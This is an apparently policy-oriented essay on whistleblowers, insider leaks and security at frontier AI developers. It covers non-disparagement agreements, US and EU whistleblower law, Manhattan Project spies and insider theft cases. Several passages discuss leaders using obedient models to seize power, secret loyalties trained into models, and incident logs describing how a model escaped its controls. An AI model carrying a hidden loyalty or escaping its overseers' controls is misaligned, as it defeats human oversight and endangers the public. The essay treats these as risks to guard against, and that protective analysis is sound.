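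The 30 whistleblowers were mostly established people. Their average age was 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and most cases involved organisations with more than 10,000 staff. At least 27 were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Between a fifth and a third of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing, which gives some slight reason to hope that a leader's own accomplices might turn on him.

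Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organisation, and the other half went straight to an outsider. At least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years. The governments that Snowden, Pasechnik and Vanunu exposed had kept their secrets much longer, for a decade or more, but a leader with obedient AI might need only months of secrecy.

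| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Beri and Baker compared whistleblowers' own accounts with other people's, because people would rather report a noble motive than a selfish one. Other things besides fear of retaliation also held the whistleblowers back. At least 47% stood to lose social standing, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Beri and Baker expect the loss of standing to be high in AI, where many researchers know one another.

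Like the famous state secrets, these cases cannot show how often insiders speak, because everyone in the sample spoke and eventually got a result. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation. They looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent, but found too little to publish as data.

The sample's bias towards famous cases could make the retaliation figure too high or too low. Dramatic persecution makes a good news story, but a case may never reach any list if the employer quietly ends the person's career. With only 30 cases, even a representative sample would be compatible with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 39% to 81%. Still, an employee could reasonably expect some kind of retaliation.

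### The agreements OpenAI gave departing staff

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes how, in 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a broad agreement and giving up their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause that would have barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even if the criticism was based entirely on public facts.

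Kokotajlo, who later forecast that companies would keep AGI secret, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts.

Publicity rather than a court achieved this, and LawAI notes that the law that had let OpenAI apply the pressure stayed the same. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, though they sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that would silence a legitimate whistleblower. An employee deciding whether to sign cannot know how a judge would rule, and few people would risk $2 million to find out. The clause was also aimed at departing employees, who would otherwise have been freer than their colleagues to say what they thought.

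Kokotajlo was also one of the 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. The letter complained that whistleblower law did not protect people who reported dangers that were not yet illegal, and that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

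The letter asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to let staff criticise them openly, and to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its boldest request was that companies not punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. This offered a way round the gap in the law, because the agreements might be illegal even if the AI risks that worried the employees involved nothing illegal.

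Retaliation can also be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and they couldn't tell when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn either. Other employees deciding whether to speak therefore have to guess whether these dismissals were retaliation.

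### Why employers want confidentiality

Employers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a competitor's weights and methods by hiring one employee who had access to them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research that others could soon copy. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign states reproduce it.

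American law lets whistleblowers disclose trade secrets in limited circumstances. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Someone who wrongfully discloses one may face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people from both if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who disclosed a trade secret to an official because she thought a lawful experiment was dangerous would not have that immunity.

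The case for keeping model weights and methods secret is strong, but it hardly supports a lifelong ban on criticism based on public facts. Defamation law already deals with false accusations from former staff, which a company might fear would damage its reputation and make hiring harder. A company whose product might endanger the public has a weak claim to protection from true accusations.

Reformers mostly accept that companies may keep technical secrets. Senator Grassley's office objects to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage staff from going to the federal government, including Congress. LawAI suggests a hotline or government office that could receive AI disclosures securely, and notes that employers might worry less if this were the only route the law protected. But the law would then not protect public disclosure, which the Right to Warn letter wanted as a last resort,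 and a whistleblower would have no other protected route if the office did nothing.

### Who is protected, and for telling what

An insider needs to know whether a whistleblower law covers her, what she may report and to whom, and what remedies she has if her employer punishes her. The next table compares two California laws, the European Union's rules and a federal bill, not yet law, that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025.

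| | Who | For telling what | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees of any company or public body | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, or colleagues who can investigate | A lawsuit for damages or the job back |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work includes managing the gravest risks | Danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, or colleagues who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees, with no explicit right to compensation |
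| EU AI Act, Article 87, with the whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | A suspected breach of the AI Act | An internal channel, a public authority, or in some cases the public | Remedies under national law, with the employer having to justify its action |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Supervisors, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | The job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

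Section 1102.5 matters most at present, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It covers reports about violations of any local, state or federal law, but not reports about dangers that break no law, which is the gap that the Right to Warn letter complained about. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that its model can be tricked into helping someone make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no law by doing so, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who alerts the government. Illinois has a broader rule, under which an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety.

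SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect at the start of 2026 and closes part of the gap. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an opinion piece by two lawyers at a whistleblower firm, credits it with requiring some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels but calls its standard for protection prohibitively high. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

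The drafters of that list had misuse by outsiders and uncontrolled AI in mind. A chief executive's use of a perfectly obedient model to take over a government may not fit any part of it, because a human would be supervising the model throughout. SB 53's special protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An administrator or executive assistant who comes across a plot therefore lacks it, although such people may be the hardest for a leader to screen.

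The European rules protect more people and more ways of reporting. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they may go to a public authority without trying their employer first. They may also be protected if they go to the press after an authority has failed to act on their report in time, usually within three months. The same applies if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger, or have good reason to think that an authority would expose them to retaliation or is colluding with the wrongdoer. None of the three American laws in the table protects disclosure to a newspaper. However, the EU rules are of little use to someone working in San Francisco for an American company.

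### A researcher finds an unlogged account

Suppose that a researcher at a large Californian AI company, while checking how much computing power her experiments use, discovers that a senior executive has access to an unrestricted version of the company's newest model, without the training that makes the public version refuse dangerous requests. Nobody logs what he asks it to do. Her only evidence is an access list, so she can't tell whether he is testing the model for a confidential customer or planning a coup.

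Section 1102.5 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a law, and no general American law requires a company to record its executives' use of its models. Her best argument relies indirectly on SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and how they protect unreleased weights from misuse by insiders. If her company's framework commits it to logging all access to unreleased models, the executive's exemption probably violates state law. Section 1102.5 would then protect her for reporting it, even though her job has nothing to do with safety.

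If the framework says nothing about logging, she may have no protection. A company can therefore limit what its staff may safely report by promising less in public. Kokotajlo's proposed safety case would expand what staff could safely report, if it were specific and the law treated a false statement in it as a violation.

SB 53's whistleblower clause would help her less. She would first have to show that her job made her a covered employee. She would then need reasonable cause to believe that the unlogged account created a specific and substantial danger of one of the listed catastrophes, or that the company had violated the Act. The account is worrying because it could be used for almost anything, which is different from posing a specific danger.

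If she worked in the company's Paris office, she might argue that the account breached the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and keep the models secure. The company could answer that the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. She would have a better case if the unrestricted version came from a model the company already sold. Even if she was wrong about the Act, the directive would protect her as long as her belief was reasonable.

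The federal bill would probably protect her best, although it was written with thieves and foreign powers in mind. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". An account that leaves no record is such a lapse, since the executive, or anyone who stole his password, might use it to copy the model. She could report it to a member of Congress without proving what he intended. She might also report that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, but she would need more evidence for that.

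If the company fired her, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and she could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This rule would help in disputes like the one over the safety executive, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal. A researcher earning $400,000 a year who won after 18 months could recover $1.2 million in doubled back pay, plus other damages and her legal costs.

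The bill would have given Kokotajlo only part of what he wanted in 2024. Its rights override any contract, so OpenAI could not have taken his equity for telling Congress about a danger the bill covers. But he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill protects only disclosures to officials, Congress and people within the company. As the bill is worded, a company might still be able to enforce a promise not to criticise it in public.

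### Whether money should reward whistleblowers

The Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward. Beri and Baker would add one, modelled on the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. At least eight people in their sample had some financial motive, although only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Critics worry that rewards attract false reports and might weaken people's sense of duty. Beri and Baker reply that investigators can filter out false reports if they have enough staff, and that there is conflicting experimental evidence about the effect on duty.

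The sums at stake in AI make it difficult for rewards to offset an insider's losses. To offset a loss of $2 million, a guaranteed reward of 10–30% of the penalty would require a penalty of roughly $7 million to $20 million. If the whistleblower thought she had only a 5% chance of a reward, the penalty would have to be about $130 million to $400 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Many of those tips were surely worthless, so these figures do not show the odds of an award for a good tip, but they would do little to reassure someone with a lot to lose.

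Rewards also work better against fraud than against a seizure of power. If the leader succeeds, there may be no independent court left to fine him. If the whistleblower stops him early, before he has done anything clearly illegal, there may be no fine to pay her from. A government could solve the second problem by paying her for the value of the warning instead of giving her a share of a fine.

### What happened to the federal bill

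Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) on 15 May 2025. Its House counterpart is H.R.3460. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy, rather than to Grassley's committee. The Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to Cassidy to support the bill.

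In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Legal 500 reported the attempt but did not name an objector. The bill was still pending in November. Unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

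They would do so in a Senate with a new Democratic majority, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts at 56 to 44. The roundup also found the party's leaders eager to investigate technology companies. Three of the bill's original six Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the election may help it. But opponents can usually delay a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate, so this one would still need Republican support.

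State protections are also uncertain. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI systems, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a clause that would bar states from setting their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The bill author's office later said that more protective state laws could stand.

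Removing SB 53's other duties could weaken protection for whistleblowers even if Congress left the states' whistleblower clauses alone. Section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, so the Californian researcher would lose her argument about the published framework unless a federal rule imposed a similar duty. In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue passed a House committee without dissent early in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

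### If the government classifies the project

All of this depends on the insider being able to lawfully show somebody the evidence. If the government ran the project or classified its work, most of the people she could otherwise turn to would not be allowed to see that evidence.

The House Intelligence Committee said Snowden should have used the channel set up by the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The act lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can send it on to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees and contractors can also go to the committees directly if they follow instructions for keeping the information secure. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy.

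A president can obstruct this route, at least for a while. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received it about six weeks after the official filed it. By then its existence was public and the House had opened an impeachment inquiry.

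A 2012 presidential directive and later statutes banned reprisals, which the 1998 Act had not done, and in 2018 Congress extended the protection to the intelligence agencies' contractors. But whistleblowers in these agencies generally cannot sue their employer the way they could under the AI bill. They must rely on inspectors general and agency heads, and the president is responsible for enforcement. An agency can also end a career by withdrawing a security clearance, and courts rarely review such decisions. If the president or someone close to him were misusing the AI, the whistleblower would have to seek protection from the president's subordinates.

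A state project would also need inspectors and evaluators whose job was to report faults. Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have stronger rights, but some court decisions have made those rights harder to use for people who report problems as part of their duties. Capitol Releases describes a bill by Grassley and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden that would let such employees win by showing that their report was a contributing factor in their punishment, as other government whistleblowers can. Without that change, inspectors and evaluators might have a weaker claim than a colleague who found the same problem by chance, even though they have the best view of the project.

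Anyone who goes to the press instead risks prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors used to charge Snowden. It forbids passing national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, and each offence carries up to ten years in prison. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a defendant cannot win by proving that the disclosure exposed a crime or benefited the public, and judges have often refused to let juries hear evidence about motive. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity. The two whose identities came out against their will, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked classified files, and both went to prison.

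The European rules would not fill the gap. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. The federal AI bill would not create a new legal way to disclose secrets either, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure.

Suppose the researcher with the access list works on a classified national project. She can tell her supervisor, an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, a congressional committee. She has a good case if the executive broke the project's rules by exempting himself from logging, but if the president approved the exemption, officials can say that she merely disagrees with a lawful decision. She can't show the list to a journalist or an outside engineer, or even to her own lawyer if he lacks the right clearance. She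 could go to prison for sending it to a newspaper, even if the executive were using the model to plan a coup.

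## Leaks that expose misconduct and leaks that give away the technology

The secrecy rules that could send this researcher to prison for showing a newspaper her access list would also apply to a colleague who sold the model abroad. Both would be using access that they need for their jobs. A project that lets more people see its work therefore gains potential thieves along with potential witnesses. At least two physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and one later explained that he had feared an American monopoly.

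### What Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the project with a British team. Britain's security service, MI5, records in *Klaus Fuchs* that he admitted spying for the Soviet Union since 1942. Early in 1944 he described two ways of separating the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, and in March he handed over another fifty pages, according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. In June 1945 he gave his courier the main elements of the bomb's design at a meeting in Santa Fe, according to Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs*. The Nuclear Museum adds that he passed on detailed information about the hydrogen bomb.

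Theodore Hall was 19 and working at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. He apparently described the plutonium bomb, the more sophisticated of the project's two designs and the one the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* suggests that he supplied secrets from Los Alamos before Fuchs did. Soviet scientists could check the two physicists' reports against each other.

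Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly modest. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the bomb, said in an interview that it saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. It also describes a quarrel in the 1990s, when former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb and indignant scientists published the secret record of their own work. The scientists, who like the officers had reputations to defend, agreed that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches but said it had left them many questions to solve.

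Frank Close, a biographer of Fuchs, thinks Fuchs's information formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. Even if he is right, the information may have saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. As Flerov pointed out, the country still had to build its own reactors and make its own plutonium, and a stolen design could not speed that up much. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, had expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

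### A secret from Congress but not from Moscow

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in military spending, asked about the project's factories but dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. In 1944 the project's leaders told a few senior members of Congress about the project, because they needed Congress to approve the money. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945. When he told Stalin that July about a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise, since his spies had been reporting on the project for years.

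Siloing worked well against factory workers and legislators, who could do their jobs without understanding the bomb, but badly against Fuchs, who needed to know the design to work on it.

Truman's committee and the Soviet government also wanted different information. A senator would have asked how much the project cost, what it was for and who would decide whether to use the result. Soviet physicists wanted to know how to separate uranium and how to detonate plutonium. An insider could have answered all the senator's questions without helping the physicists much, beyond confirming that the Americans took the bomb seriously.

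Something similar happened after the war with Venona, the programme in which American codebreakers deciphered Soviet cables in the 1940s. In 1949 the cables led them to Fuchs, whom a British court sentenced to 14 years in prison. The cables also pointed to Hall, but prosecutors never charged him. The Justice Department would not explain why, but former intelligence officials quoted in The Moscow Times' *US files reveal extent of Soviet infiltration* noted that the government had been unwilling to reveal the intercepts. The Soviets already knew about Venona, so the government kept the secret mainly from Americans until 1995, when, as Tyson recounts in *Read Venona Intercepts*, the National Security Agency published the translations.

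### Hall's case for breaking a monopoly

In 1997 Hall gave two written statements for a book about him. The Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* reported that he did not admit to any specific act of espionage but made clear that he had thought the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb. His wife recalled him explaining in 1947 that America "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to everyone else. Fuchs justified himself similarly, saying that the science was too important to belong to one faction.

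Hall's case is difficult for anyone who wants insiders to resist concentrated power, because he opposed an American monopoly on the bomb and no official channel could have prevented one. Telling Congress might have changed which Americans controlled the bomb, but the United States would still have been the only country that had it.

The journalist David Lindorff defends Hall. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) summarises his argument that Hall and Fuchs ended the US nuclear monopoly and so made mutual deterrence possible, with neither side daring to attack for fear of retaliation. History gives this some support. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had them, and the two superpowers never fought a large-scale war directly against each other.

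However, if the spies saved only one or two years, the monopoly would have ended by about 1951 without them. Lindorff therefore needs to show that the United States would have done something terrible in that extra time. It might have, because the Korean War began in June 1950 and American leaders discussed using the bomb there. But some historians think that having his own bomb made Stalin readier to approve the North Korean invasion that started the war. The United States had also failed to dictate to Moscow during its four years of monopoly, although it had few bombs for much of that time.

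Hall also shifted power from a country with elections to Stalin, who faced fewer checks than any American president. Deterrence brought decades in which an accident or a misjudgement could have killed hundreds of millions of people, and luck may be part of the reason that never happened. Hall's fear of a monopoly was reasonable, but that does not mean he made the world safer.

### How far Hall's reasoning applies to AI

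An AI researcher with Hall's beliefs might copy a model's weights and give them to a rival government, or publish them. Whoever obtained the weights would be much closer to having the technology than Soviet scientists were in 1945. They would still need chips to run the model, but they would not have to train it. If training had cost a billion dollars, they would save nearly all of that.

Even so, they might not match the original project. Suppose the project has a million chips and the recipient has 20,000 of the same kind. The recipient can run only one copy of the model for every 50 the project runs. If AI systems are doing the research, the project will also improve its model faster, and the stolen copy may soon be out of date. But a terrorist group might need to run only one copy, and only for long enough to get help with a weapon. Stealing the weights could therefore greatly increase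 misuse by outsiders while doing little to weaken the project's leaders.

Deterrence works less well in this case too. It depended on a few governments that knew who their enemies were and had cities that could be destroyed in retaliation. Criminals who use stolen weights may be impossible to identify. Forethought notes that theft matters more if AI favours technologies in which attack is much easier than defence. Theft by China would also shrink the American lead, which could intensify the race and leave less time for safety work.

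Leaking the technology is also a weak safeguard against a coup. The Soviet bomb may have restrained American actions against the Soviet Union, but it did not protect Americans from their own government. Similarly, a Chinese copy of an American model would do little to help Congress if the president were using the original to take control of the army. The copy might even have a secret loyalty that the president had trained into the original.

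Hall's reasoning is most persuasive if one project is about to gain a permanent advantage and no domestic institution can restrain it. An insider might then think that any second holder of the technology was better than none. She would need to be right about the project's lead, its leaders' intentions and the recipient's intentions. If she were wrong, the leak could not be undone, unlike most whistleblowers' mistakes. Where domestic institutions still work, a government can achieve much of what Hall wanted by giving legislators, auditors and competing companies monitored access to the model.

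### Insider theft at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. They described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

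A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported a sentence of one day less than a year in prison. By October he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The trade secrets did not include model weights, and Ding was not trying to expose misconduct, but he was able to keep copying files for about a year.

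A case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. FBI agents arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the allegations in the criminal complaint:

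- Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, although he had no authority to use it.
- A camera that OpenAI added after finding the device recorded him entering the room and checking behind the television.
- Staff found an unattended bag that held his wallet, his identification and a similar recording device.

In October prosecutors emphasised Alfozan's contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and said he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. His lawyer replied that Alfozan had a US citizenship interview in November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

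By late November prosecutors had narrowed their claims, telling the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer could have such material for ordinary reasons. The judge said as he granted bail, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

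OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported that staff used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and business partnerships, and a microphone there could pick up those discussions without any such access. If executives had been planning a coup there, the same recording would have contained both evidence of the plot and research results.

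Some former OpenAI employees told Reuters they were not surprised by the discovery. The Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express, drew on five people who described years of internal complaints about security. Staff had warned executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The company stored most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

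Outsiders have also breached AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, though the company said he reached only messaging channels open to all its staff. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached OpenAI's main code repository. Anthropic also had a breach in October, when another security firm said it had read staff discussions of sensitive model details.

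OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the weights, outside the main repository under strict controls. Two of Reuters' sources agreed that the company was changing, and one said an executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Most of the critics were anonymous and some were describing earlier years, while OpenAI had an interest in reassuring investors before a stock market listing. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI guarded the weights well but not the ideas behind them.

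There is less public evidence about whether an insider could take the model weights. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are confident that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory, but much of their evidence is anonymous. OpenAI's assurance concerns one employee, and the company gave it while the FBI was still investigating. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think secrets leave AI companies, but little basis for estimating how likely an insider is to steal a particular model.

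### What each kind of information is worth

An insider who wants to expose misuse rarely needs to reveal how to build the system. This table ranks seven kinds of information from 1 (most valuable) to 7 (least valuable). The order is a rough judgement. "The public" includes the legislators and courts that act for it.

| Kind of information | Value to the public | Value to an imitator |
|---|---|---|
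| Who has access, and for what | 1: shows who could misuse the system and who has escaped the usual controls | 7: has almost no technical content |
| Incident logs | 2: show what went wrong and whether leaders hid it | 5: may reveal weaknesses that nobody has repaired |
| Test results | 3: show what the leaders could do with the system | 4: show which goals are within reach |
| That a system exists | 4: tells legislators that they have something to ask about | 6: gives encouragement but little else |
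| Training methods | 5: may prove that someone planted a secret loyalty | 2: can save years of experiments |
| Weights | 6: let experts test the system themselves | 1: are the system |
| Architecture | 7: seldom has much to do with misuse | 3: can make a competitor's model cheaper or better |

The documents that best expose misconduct tend to give away the least technology. An access list could reveal that a chief executive uses an unlogged model every night, but a competitor could not use it to train anything. Incident logs need a little more care, because a description of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it. A company could give the full log to a regulator immediately and publish it after fixing the fault.

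People disagree more about test results. A legislature can hardly judge how dangerous a leader might be without knowing what his systems can do. But a competitor who learns that a model can run a month-long research project by itself knows that the goal is achievable, just as every government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. A high score could also make the weights more attractive to thieves. A full record of the test would reveal more than the score, and might include the model's instructions for making a pathogen. For most capabilities, publishing the score and keeping the record for auditors seems a reasonable compromise.

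Leaking a model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, usually has little public value. One exception would be if a company switched to a design that reasoned in a form people could not read. Its overseers would have good reason to know that, but they would not need a diagram of the model. How much a leaked architecture would help competitors is uncertain. Engineers who change jobs take many such ideas with them, so a leak may give competitors only what they would soon have learned. But if a design halved the cost of a billion-dollar training run, each competitor that copied it could save $500 million.

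The two kinds of leak are hardest to separate when the training method is the misconduct. To prove that a chief executive planted a secret loyalty in a model, an insider may need to show the training examples that created it, and those examples would help anyone who wanted to do the same. She could describe the method to the public in general terms and give the examples only to auditors or a court. The model's weights can be evidence too, because experts might test them for the loyalty, but the experts can do that on the project's own computers.

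### Whether wider access does more good than harm

Openness helps overall if it prevents more harm from misuse by those in control than it adds from misuse by outsiders. For example, a company might have to decide whether 50 or 1,000 of its staff (invented figures) can see some part of its work.

Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that the leaders attempt a coup. If they do, each person who can see the work has a 0.5% chance of exposing them. If anyone does expose them, there is a 50% chance that outsiders act in time to stop the coup. Otherwise it succeeds. Widening access from 50 people to 1,000 raises the chance that an attempt is exposed from 22% to 99%. This lowers the overall chance of a successful coup that year by about four percentage points.

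Suppose also that each person has a 0.01% chance per year of stealing what they can see. Wider access then raises the chance of at least one theft from 0.5% to 9.5%. Each person is fifty times less likely to steal than to speak out, but the risk of theft exists even when the leaders do nothing wrong.

If staff can see the weights, and a theft would be as harmful as a coup, the company should restrict access to 50 people. Wider access would be worthwhile only if a coup were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a theft. But if staff can see only a record of who uses the model and for what, stealing it might do a hundredth as much harm, and the case for wider access becomes very strong. Witnesses seldom need the weights to notice misuse, so a company can show the record to many people while still restricting access to the model to a few.

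Real figures would differ, and some would change together. A foreign intelligence service can try to recruit one of the thousand, which would raise the risk of theft. Leaders who expect exposure may never attempt a coup, which would add to the benefit. The two kinds of misuse can also overlap. If a dictator stole the weights and used them to control his own population, he would be an outsider from the company's point of view but the person in control from his citizens' point of view.

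### Security that limits leaders as well as thieves

Some security measures reduce both kinds of misuse, so a company that adopts them does not have to choose.

| Measure | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by those in control | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent logs of who uses the strongest models and for what | Falls | Falls | Someone independent of the executives also holds the logs |
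| Approval by several people before anyone copies weights or removes safeguards | Falls | Falls | The approvers do not all depend on the same leader |
| The same limits for executives as for staff | Falls | Falls | Security staff can refuse the chief executive |
| A cap on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights | Falls | Little change | Nobody can lift the cap alone |
| Siloing | Usually falls | Rises | None removes the trade-off, though shared records can soften it |
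| Searching staff messages for leaks | Falls | Rises | An independent body limits what the searchers may look for |

An executive's exemption from controls is dangerous even if he is honest, because a thief could exploit it. Security staff can therefore object to it as a theft risk without accusing him of planning anything.

Logs can also expose whistleblowers. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors cited Alfozan's alleged questions to an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Such records can help catch a spy, but if only the executives' security team can read them, that team could also use them to find an employee who had been checking a suspicious training run. It might also overlook what the executives themselves had asked. An outside auditor with a copy of the logs would make both abuses harder to hide.

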